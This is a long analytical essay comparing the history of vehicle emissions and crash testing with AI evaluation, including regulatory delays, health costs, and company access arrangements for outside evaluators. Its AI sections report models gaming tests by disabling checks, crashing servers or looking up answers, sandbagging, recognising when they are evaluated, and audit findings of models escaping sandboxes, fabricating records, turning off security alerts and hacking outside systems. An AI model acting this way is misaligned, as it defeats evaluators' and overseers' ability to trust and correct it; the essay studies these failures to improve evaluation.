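| CO2 gap, EU | 2012 at the latest | November 2016 | March 2014 | September 2017 (new models), September 2018 (all new cars) | At least 5 years |

Most of the European dates come from *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which two members of the European Parliament wrote for its committee of inquiry.

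The delay has a fairly clear starting point only in the passenger-side case. On the driver side, Volvo was running its own small overlap tests in the late 1980s, but IIHS didn't introduce the older test, whose gap the small overlap test later filled, until 1995. The driver-side delay was probably much shorter than the 17 years between the two IIHS tests, because the gap mattered more once cars did well in the older one.

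The 1997 date for trucks is when EPA says it learned of the software, not when the public did. The earlier dates come from the trucking association official, who said the agency had known for seven to nine years. The 1998 limits bound only the seven companies that settled.

The CO2 gap grew gradually, so the failure has no single date. By 2012 ICCT and TNO had both documented parts of the problem. Acknowledgement came in 2016 with the European Commission's *Closing the gap between light-duty vehicle real-world CO2 emissions and laboratory testing*, an opinion from its scientific advisers. The new laboratory procedure had already been adopted by then, because a United Nations body had decided in November 2007 to start work on it. The replacement took almost ten years from that decision.

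### Car NOx in Europe

Gieseke and Gerbrandy report that the Commission, national authorities and many others had known since at least 2004–05 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Legislators preparing the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards at the time kept the old test cycle because they wanted to reduce soot quickly. In 2007 they told the Commission to revise the cycle if it no longer reflected real driving.

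The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, tested 12 cars on four routes and published its report in January 2011. On average, the diesels emitted two to four times their NOx limit, and up to 14 times the limit in some sections of a trip. The petrol cars generally controlled their emissions well.

The sample was small, and the researchers had rented most of the cars, so they couldn't check whether the owners had maintained them properly. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions* explains that the studies were meant to test whether road testing was feasible, not whether particular cars complied. The original reports identified the cars only by letters. The Commission named the models in 2015, and two of the six diesels in the first study were Volkswagens.

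Larger studies had similar results. ICCT cites a British study of more than 80,000 vehicles, which found that NOx emissions from light diesels had changed little in about 20 years. Before the Euro 6 standard took effect in 2014, the Joint Research Centre's *Will Euro 6 reduce the NOx emissions of new diesel cars?* warned that the standard might not reduce on-road emissions enough.

The Commission set up a working group on road testing in January 2011. The group planned to choose a method by February 2012 and finish the legal text by September 2013, so that the test could apply when Euro 6 began in 2014. It chose portable instruments a year late, in February 2013. The Commission finished the first part of the text in November 2014, and national governments approved it in May 2015. That part described how to run the test but did not set limits, which followed in October 2015.

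A founding paper for the group left the legal arrangements for Euro 6 cars "to be decided elsewhere". The group could therefore develop a good test but could not decide when cars had to pass it. The paper is filed in the German parliament's records with the Joint Research Centre's *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with Portable Emission Measurement Systems* (2011).

Officials also misjudged the cause, generally blaming the unrealistic test cycle and engines that manufacturers had optimised for it. No European authority looked for defeat devices before September 2015, although the United States had found them in cars by 1995, when General Motors agreed to spend about $45 million to settle charges over 470,000 Cadillacs, and in trucks in 1998. The Joint Research Centre had also discussed the possibility of defeat devices in 2013. European law already banned them, so an authority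 that suspected cheating could have investigated without waiting for a new test.

The inquiry found that the Commission's failure to revise the test in time was maladministration, and that most member states had failed in their duty by not taking part in the working group. Parliament was one of the legislators that had kept the old cycle in 2007, so it was not a neutral judge. But the inquiry's account of the delay rests partly on minutes and letters, not only on its members' opinions.

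### Which explanations fit the dates

Some manufacturers and national governments told the inquiry that portable instruments had taken time to become good enough. This is a fair explanation for the early years. The instruments designed for trucks were bulky, and in the first half of 2007 researchers were still developing recommendations for installing them in light vehicles, according to the European Commission. But in November 2010 the Joint Research Centre judged the method robust enough for regulation, and governments took almost five more years to agree on limits. The instruments didn't need to be perfect, either. If a car emits three times the limit, an instrument that reads 30% too low will still show more than twice the limit.

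The other cases count against this explanation too. Anyone could estimate the CO2 gap from fuel records, yet that change also took at least five years. EPA imposed not-to-exceed limits on trucks before it had a portable system that could check them properly.

Industry resistance explains more of the delay. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that industry representatives had repeatedly reopened questions the working group considered settled. Three meetings in 2016 each had 43 to 47 attendees, including 21 to 23 from car manufacturers, 9 to 12 from other parts of the industry, and only one or two from research institutes or civil society. Those meetings took place after the vote on limits, but the inquiry concluded that industry experts had made up over half of the group's participants. This was partly because the Commission lacked technical experts and campaign groups couldn't afford to attend so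 many meetings.

American truck makers also resisted, but the EPA could withhold the certificates they needed for their 1999 engines. Resistance causes a long delay only if manufacturers, or governments that sympathise with them, can hold up the decision.

Divided authority made delay possible in Europe. One Commission department was responsible for emission standards and another for air quality, and national governments had to approve the rules. In January 2013 Denmark's environment minister called the timetable "unacceptable", and the following month the environment commissioner urged the industry commissioner to avoid further delays. The industry commissioner replied that the test would apply from 2017 at the latest. In March 2015 six governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, prevented the majority needed for the first set of rules, which delayed them by only eight weeks.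 Government opposition had a more lasting effect in October, when 11 governments opposed the Commission's stricter proposal for NOx limits and settled for weaker ones.

Divided authority is the explanation for the delays that best fits the table. IIHS controls its own tests, and EPA sets American emission standards, certifies vehicles and is responsible for air quality. Both could act within about two years of the evidence, though for EPA this relies on its own account of what it knew. But five cases are too few to prove the explanation, and a single authority can also be slow. Congress ordered an automatic braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA's current deadline for it is September 2029.

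Weak penalties probably contributed less to the delay. Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's work, records the inquiry's finding that authorities had ordered no recalls and withdrawn no type approvals. Manufacturers therefore had little to lose from high emissions on the road, and little reason to support a test that would reveal them. But penalties don't determine how quickly a regulator can rewrite a test, and IIHS revised its tests quickly even though it couldn't penalise anyone.

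The Volkswagen scandal may have prevented another postponement of Europe's limits, but it didn't bring their start date forward. The inquiry found that the work had accelerated, and governments voted on the limits only 40 days after EPA's notice of violation. But the Commission had been promising since 2012 to have limits by 2017, and governments had approved the road test itself four months before the notice. Europe had also introduced road tests for trucks without any comparable scandal.

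### Did private raters move faster because they bind no one?

IIHS introduced its passenger-side test about a year after publishing the evidence. It could act that quickly partly because a poor rating, unlike a failed safety standard, doesn't keep a car off the market.

Manufacturers still need time to redesign their cars for a new rating, but buyers can see the poor scores in the meantime. IIHS reported that by 2023, seven years after it published the passenger-side results, virtually every vehicle it tested did well on both sides. Europe's on-road emissions limits applied to all new cars less than nine years after the November 2010 workshop. Changing nearly all new cars therefore did not take much less time under the private rating than under the European regulation.

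Ratings that impose no requirements on carmakers can also be slow to change, as the delays to the US government's own ratings show. Private testers can be slow too when nothing forces them to look for a gap. IIHS doesn't have to consult the public as NHTSA does, but it still took 27 years to add a back-seat dummy to its main frontal test.

### What the delay cost

The best-known study of the harm, *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017), estimated that diesel cars, vans, trucks and buses emitted 4.6 million tons of NOx above certified limits in 2015, and that this excess caused about 38,000 premature deaths worldwide.

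The researchers used more than 30 studies of real-world emissions, covering thousands of vehicles, to estimate NOx for each region, vehicle type and emission standard. The 11 markets they studied accounted for about 80% of the world's new diesel sales. They then calculated how much NOx the same vehicles would have emitted if all had met their limits, and took the difference as the excess. They used an atmospheric model to estimate the fine particles and ozone this excess produced, and a health model to estimate the resulting deaths.

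The 95% confidence interval for the number of deaths runs from 23,000 to 47,000. *Global Climate and Human Health Effects* provides a rough check, attributing 89,100 deaths in 2015 to all emissions from diesel vehicles (interval 40,600 to 128,900). Anenberg and colleagues put the total for diesel NOx alone, including emissions within the limits, at 107,600. The two results are compatible, but the 89,100 estimate is lower even though it covers more pollutants, so the *Nature* figures may be somewhat high.

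Most of the 38,000 deaths were unrelated to Europe's delay over cars. ICCT's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts of excess nitrogen oxide emissions* reports that trucks and buses emitted 76% of the excess and that many of the deaths were in China and India. ICCT attributes six out of ten deaths to light diesel vehicles in the EU, which must mean six out of ten of the EU's own 11,500 deaths, or about 6,900 a year.

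A new test affects only new cars, so the deaths caused by a year's delay are spread over the many years those cars stay on the road. If every year's cars were alike, one year's cars would emit as much excess NOx over their lifetimes as the whole fleet emits in a single year. Each year of delay would therefore eventually cause about 6,900 deaths if the new test eliminated the excess completely. Anenberg and colleagues expected the European road test to reduce Euro 6 emissions only from 5.7 to 4 times the limit, in which case a year's delay would cause about 2,500 deaths. The true figure may be higher, because newer cars have done better in road tests than that forecast.

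None of these figures separates cheating from weak tests. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimated the harm from cheating alone for one year's driving by the 482,000 affected American cars, assuming that each car drove 11,244 miles and emitted 10 to 40 times the NOx limit. The estimate was 5 to 12 deaths under one of EPA's assumptions about how dangerous the pollution is, and 22 to 50 under another. All excess diesel NOx caused about 1,100 American deaths in 2015, so Volkswagen's cheating accounted for only a small part of that total.

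There is no comparable estimate for Europe, and Volkswagen sold far more of these cars outside the United States. Anenberg and colleagues thought that most of the worldwide excess came from weak certification procedures that legally allowed higher emissions on the road. But they wrote this in 2017, five years before the EU Court of Justice ruled that a common type of temperature-dependent software was a defeat device. Under that ruling, some of the European excess they attributed to weak procedures was already illegal.

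## Whether the comparison with AI evaluation holds

An AI evaluation usually gives a model a set of tasks and scores what it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes evaluations as tasks that correspond to real problems, combined with automatic graders. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as hacking or helping someone make a weapon. In a hacking test, evaluators might set up a server with a known security flaw, let the model run code, and check whether it exploits the flaw.

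A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation is good news, as it is on an emissions test. But an emissions test measures what a car does on the rollers, while a dangerous capability evaluation has to establish what a model *could* do for someone who tried hard to misuse it.

### The argument from cars to AI

The argument that AI evaluation can mature as vehicle testing did has five premises:

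1. Vehicle tests began with serious flaws.
2. Using the tests exposed the flaws.
3. Institutions corrected them.
4. Cars became safer and cleaner as a result.
5. AI evaluation resembles vehicle testing in the respects that made this possible.

Weidinger and colleagues emphasize this argument, particularly the role of repeated refinement. Early road safety efforts focused on drivers, through education, licences and drink-driving laws. As accidents kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car, an idea that in Europe later extended to pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to revise what they measure in a similar way, by comparing test results with what happens after release. For example, if a model's code works but people often misunderstand it, evaluators could start testing whether the code is readable.

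In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of problems with AI benchmarks and still saw no reason why AI couldn't have safety assurances like those for cars and aircraft. But they didn't argue the comparison in detail, and they concluded that benchmarks can't yet provide such assurances on their own. They work at the Joint Research Centre, which developed Europe's on-road emissions test.

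*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) opens with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and advises evaluators always to assume that someone will try to beat the test. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, had helped run a competition for AI systems that marked tumours on brain scans and indicated where they were unsure. Some participants exploited a flaw in the scoring formula to get better scores without building safer systems, so the organisers improved the formula for the following year.

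American and European law both banned defeat devices, which change a car's emissions just for the test, though Gal suggests that regulators had neglected to forbid this. Regulators lacked a measurement that would reveal such a device, and AI evaluators will have the same problem if they prohibit cheating but can't detect it.

The history of vehicle testing mostly supports the first four premises, but using the tests gets too much credit for improving them. IIHS found the small overlap gap by studying real crashes, and West Virginia University's engineers found Volkswagen's high emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Running the old tests for longer would not have revealed either problem.

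The evidence on outcomes also doesn't isolate the effect of better tests. Weidinger and colleagues cite a government estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, but Ralph Nader, the safety campaigner they also cite, gave much of the credit to enforcement, including recalls. The harder question is whether AI evaluation is similar enough to vehicle testing to follow the same path.

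### Few disasters to check a test against

Crashes kill enough people that researchers can compare death rates in cars with good and poor ratings. But researchers may have no AI-assisted biological attacks to study until a disaster has happened.

Suppose five years pass without such an attack. If the risk is the same every year, evaluators still can't rule out an annual risk of about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because even with a risk that high there would be a 5% chance of five years without an attack. Evaluators can therefore learn very little from a quiet period about whether their test works.

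Acting on a test result can also remove the evidence needed to check the test. Cars with poor ratings stayed on sale, so researchers could see how many people died in them. But if an AI model does alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge, its developer may withhold it or add safeguards. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented one or the test gave a false alarm.

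Gal shows why malicious use is hard to measure even before release. In his example, an evaluator asks a cooking assistant how to take chips out of hot oil and a cake out of an oven. Both answers are safe, so the measured risk is zero. If the evaluator adds that there are no utensils, the assistant may suggest using fingers for the chips, which raises the measured risk to 0.5. If there are no gloves either, both answers may become unsafe, which raises it to 1. Someone else might always find a more harmful prompt, so the evaluator's best attempt gives only a lower bound on the true risk.

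More common harms, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, are a better match for car crashes because they happen often enough to count. But counting them requires monitoring AI systems after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026) cites a NIST report which found that such monitoring was underdeveloped and lacked even a common terminology. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the systems.

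### Models can absorb a test in training

When a car does badly in a crash test, engineers have to study the result, change the structure and build new cars. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI models, by contrast, can adapt without anyone having to understand the test first.

This can happen because developers train models partly by rewarding successful outputs. If the training tasks resemble an evaluation, a model may learn to do well on those tasks without getting much better at the real work they represent. The evaluation's questions and answers may also end up in the model's training text. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

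Eriksson and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021, but none of those posted later. It had probably memorised the earlier answers. Someone who saw only its results on the older problems would have greatly overestimated its ability.

People choose a model's training data and rewards, and they can keep a test out of both, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they claim that "nothing stands between" an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Gal recommends a private set of questions that developers never see, but he points out that developers can still tune a system to hidden questions if they keep learning whether its score has improved.

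The speed of change may be a bigger problem. Manufacturers spent years redesigning their cars for the small overlap test. Weidinger and colleagues write that people in AI evaluation expect a new benchmark to become much less useful within months. Evaluators may have to replace a test before they can learn whether it predicted anything.

On the other hand, AI evaluations are easier to repeat than crash tests, which destroy an expensive car each time. Evaluators can run a task many times and quickly change its details, which helps because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. Weidinger and colleagues stress another difference, that developers deliberately make these systems useful for a very wide range of purposes. Repetition helps less here because evaluators can't try every purpose.

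### Recognising a test without anyone programming it

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the official emissions test, but an AI model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often do this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

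Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that models' ability to detect evaluations grows with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke bad behaviour. A test may therefore seem realistic to one model but artificial to the next.

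A model can recognise a test and still behave normally, and the evidence on how often behaviour changes is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and these figures come from a single test environment. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

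Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test runs, compared with 5–24% of the real cases.

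A model's guess about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether it recognized the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. But if the result is right, evaluators can't correct every score downward on the assumption that awareness of being tested inflates it.

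When models are tested for dangerous capabilities, the main worry is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than they can. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous capability evaluations while performing normally on harmless ones. In that experiment, as in Volkswagen's cheating, people arranged the misleading results, so it isn't evidence that models sandbag without instructions.

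Sandbagging could be harder to expose than Volkswagen's software. The cars polluted every time people drove them, so anyone with the right instruments could measure the exhaust. A model that hides its hacking ability in a test may give no sign of it in ordinary use until someone asks it to hack something.

Evaluators have some ways to respond. Li and colleagues built their benchmark partly to measure how easily models can recognise particular evaluations, so that evaluators can find the least realistic ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. The equivalent for a Volkswagen would have been to disable the part of its software that recognised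 the test. But outside evaluators can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals.

### Cheating that a better grader can prevent

Other failures involve no concealment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to NIST, searched the records of its past evaluations for cases in which models had exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how it worked in practice. Hamin and Edelman give these minimum rates:

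| Evaluation | What the model did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), hacking | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

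A model can do any of this without detecting that it's being tested. If someone asks it to make a program pass its checks, it may disable the checks to do so. The fault lies in a task that leaves the answer where the model can find it, or in a grader that accepts solutions it should reject.

These cases fit the argument from car tests well. CAISI found the problems by examining its own tests after using them, and evaluators can fix many of them by restricting internet access, stating the rules clearly and improving the grader. The errors also make models look more capable than they are. In a dangerous capability evaluation, overestimating a model is usually safer than underestimating it, although it could lead a developer to restrict the model unnecessarily.

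### Evaluations without agreed standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) are suspicious of how companies and governments talk about AI evaluations. They define a standard as a technical procedure that experts have agreed on, usually with the approval of a recognised body. They argue that evaluations in other fields check whether a product meets such a standard, whereas AI evaluations come before experts have agreed on one and then take the place of that agreement. A company can choose the benchmarks that suit it and still benefit from the authority of the word "standard".

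Abdu and Jacobs give the example of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than testing for airplanes and automobiles. They interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation in favour of more technical research. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks for money for measurement, not for a delay. Still, their interpretation shows that the comparison can easily be used to argue either that governments should start using flawed tests now or that they should wait until the tests are as good as those for cars.

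The contrast with other fields is too simple for cars, where evaluation sometimes came before the government standard. IIHS didn't need a democratic process to produce a useful rating. It introduced its small overlap test when no American standard covered that type of crash, and its research on braking in the dark later influenced a federal standard.

But IIHS isn't funded by the companies whose cars it rates, whereas the companies that sell AI models also design and promote many of the evaluations. Car regulators had also set a limit on NOx before anyone caught Volkswagen exceeding it. A model's score on a hacking evaluation doesn't establish how much hacking ability is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs want experts in the harm concerned and the people AI systems affect to help make that kind of decision, along with AI engineers.

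### Near misses, partial protection and the cost of waiting

Defenders of the comparison can reply that smaller incidents can show whether a test works, so evaluators don't have to wait for a catastrophe. Weidinger and colleagues point to the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Its reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

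AI companies have near misses to learn from too. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks, trying to leave an isolated environment and fabricating records. In another case, a user asked an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it thought the request covered them. Evaluators could check whether their tests had predicted such behaviour.

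Near misses are useful only if they resemble the disasters that evaluators want to prevent, and common car crashes don't always resemble the worst ones. IIHS's original braking test represented the most common rear-end crashes but missed many of the deadliest. An AI evaluation might likewise predict everyday security mistakes well but planned attacks poorly.

A second reply is that incomplete tests still made cars safer. The small overlap test at first covered only the driver's side, but it led manufacturers to protect drivers better. Incomplete AI tests could also help by exposing dangers that developers then fix, but the benefit is less certain against deliberate misuse. An attacker may try hundreds of prompts until one works, whereas drivers don't look for the type of crash their car handles worst. Blocking half of the dangerous prompts could stop a careless attacker but only slow a persistent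 one.

Waiting for a perfect test would have left cars untested for decades. Regulators couldn't have designed today's crash or road tests at the start, because they learned what was wrong with earlier tests partly from how manufacturers responded to them. AI evaluators will probably have to learn the same way.

But a flawed test can do harm if people trust it too much. Europe's CO2 limits seemed to be working very well while emissions on the road hardly fell. An AI evaluation could create the same false confidence if a company took a low score as proof that a model was safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, provided the model didn't cheat, but it can't rule out that someone will find one later. Using an immature test to add precautions is therefore easier to justify than using one to remove them.

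## Revision and independent testing for AI evaluation

Vehicle tests improved where testers revised them, outsiders could obtain cars and measure them in ordinary driving, and a regulator could act on the results. By late 2026, AI evaluation had versions of most of these arrangements, but nearly all depended on the consent of the companies whose models were being tested.

### Two programming tests that OpenAI dropped

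SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model sees the existing code and a description of the problem, but not the tests used to grade its answer. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. AI companies then widely used it to report progress.

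By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

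That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved without already knowing the answers, a model that didn't know them could score at most about 84%, and the leading models had almost reached that score.

Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce from memory the official solution or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

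OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

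If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, which is possible because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The errors could therefore make a model look worse or better than it was. The earlier audit was unlikely to catch these lenient tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, especially because it had created SWE-bench Verified. But companies had used that benchmark for 18 months by then, and OpenAI decided when to check it.

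### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with support from OpenAI. Because the problems are unpublished, models are less likely to have memorised the answers, but outside mathematicians have less chance to notice mistakes.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. It had completed the main set in February 2025 and the hardest set that June, so the flawed versions were in use for about 15 and 11 months respectively.

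Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Someone who used the old version only to choose between models would therefore have made similar choices with the new one. But in a dangerous capability evaluation, the score itself matters more than the ranking, because a test that scores every model too low could miss the point at which one becomes dangerous.

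No timetable required either organisation to check its benchmark.

### A three-year cycle for a test that lasts a year

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 100% after roughly 11 months. If AI evaluators had revised the test every three years, as Euro NCAP does with its protocols, they could not have used it to tell the best models apart for the other 25 months of the cycle.

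Progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum, so this estimate may be too pessimistic. But even if the test had lasted twice as long, evaluators would have spent more than a year of each cycle waiting for a new one. Advance notice of a new test would also cause trouble. Carmakers had half a year between the publication of Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol and its first use, and scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 43 points in the same length of time.

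Evaluators could keep a three-year timetable for revising the rules about who tests, what access testers get and what happens after a bad result, because companies and regulators need some stability. They could change the test questions more often, for example whenever the best model passed 80% or there were signs that models had memorised answers.

They would also need to audit the questions at fixed intervals, regardless of the scores. With an audit every six months, SWE-bench Verified would have had two before February 2026. To keep results comparable, evaluators could run some older models on each new version, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.

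### Who can obtain a model

IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, and anyone can use an AI model after its release, but AI evaluators often need access before then, and to versions the public never gets. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary.

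A government tester is not necessarily in a stronger position. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needed the company's permission to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined, although the two had worked together before, and that the decision caused concern within the institute and the British government.

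In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei wanted these *embedded evaluators* to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

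Both companies have since announced terms, which the table compares with METR's earlier agreement. The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The later OpenAI terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary by thezvi that quotes the announcements at length.

| Tester | Access | Publication |
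|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model before release, including a "railfree" version | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
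| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

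METR's position at Anthropic is by far the strongest of these. Employees may share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

OpenAI's arrangements are harder to reconcile with Altman's pledge. They allow useful investigations but give evaluators far less access than employees have. thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot see the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and will not assess whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR proposed a broad survey, but its first assignment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and intends to give Transluce wider access in early 2027.

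Evaluators inside a company also need employees to speak to them freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may well be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

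### Testing models in ordinary use

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said it is "very difficult" to make evaluation results informative beyond the test settings. Emissions researchers solved a similar problem by taking their instruments onto the road. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to examine records of what models do for customers, but METR can't see Anthropic's customer data.

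Anthropic has a good reason for this restriction, since people share private and commercial information with AI models. Evaluators could instead write the questions and have Anthropic's staff search the records for the answers. METR could then check a small sample of records from customers who had agreed to take part. This would be weaker than an on-road emissions test, because the company would still control most of the measurement.

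For now, evaluators mostly look at how companies use their own models. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to work covertly against the company during internal use. Its findings will depend on how well OpenAI's monitoring detects such attempts, because an evaluator who relies on the monitoring records will probably miss any incident the monitoring misses. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had spent three weeks trying to defeat that monitoring and had found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

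METR also investigates known incidents. It worked with Redwood to document how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. It is now investigating cases in which Anthropic's models got from test environments into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Such investigations can show why tests failed to predict the behaviour, but only for incidents that someone notices.

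### Legal duties and voluntary promises

When California's regulator found high emissions in Volkswagen's cars, it could withhold approval of the next year's models until the company explained the emissions. METR can publish a worrying finding about an AI model, but it can't stop the company from releasing the model.

The European Commission has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a car under type approval, a model doesn't need a certificate before it goes on sale.

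In the United States, the main national commitment to independent testing is an accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September 2026. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and according to NPR it was a sign that no federal regulation would follow for now. A company can therefore choose its evaluator, agree to a narrow investigation and still claim to have kept the commitment.

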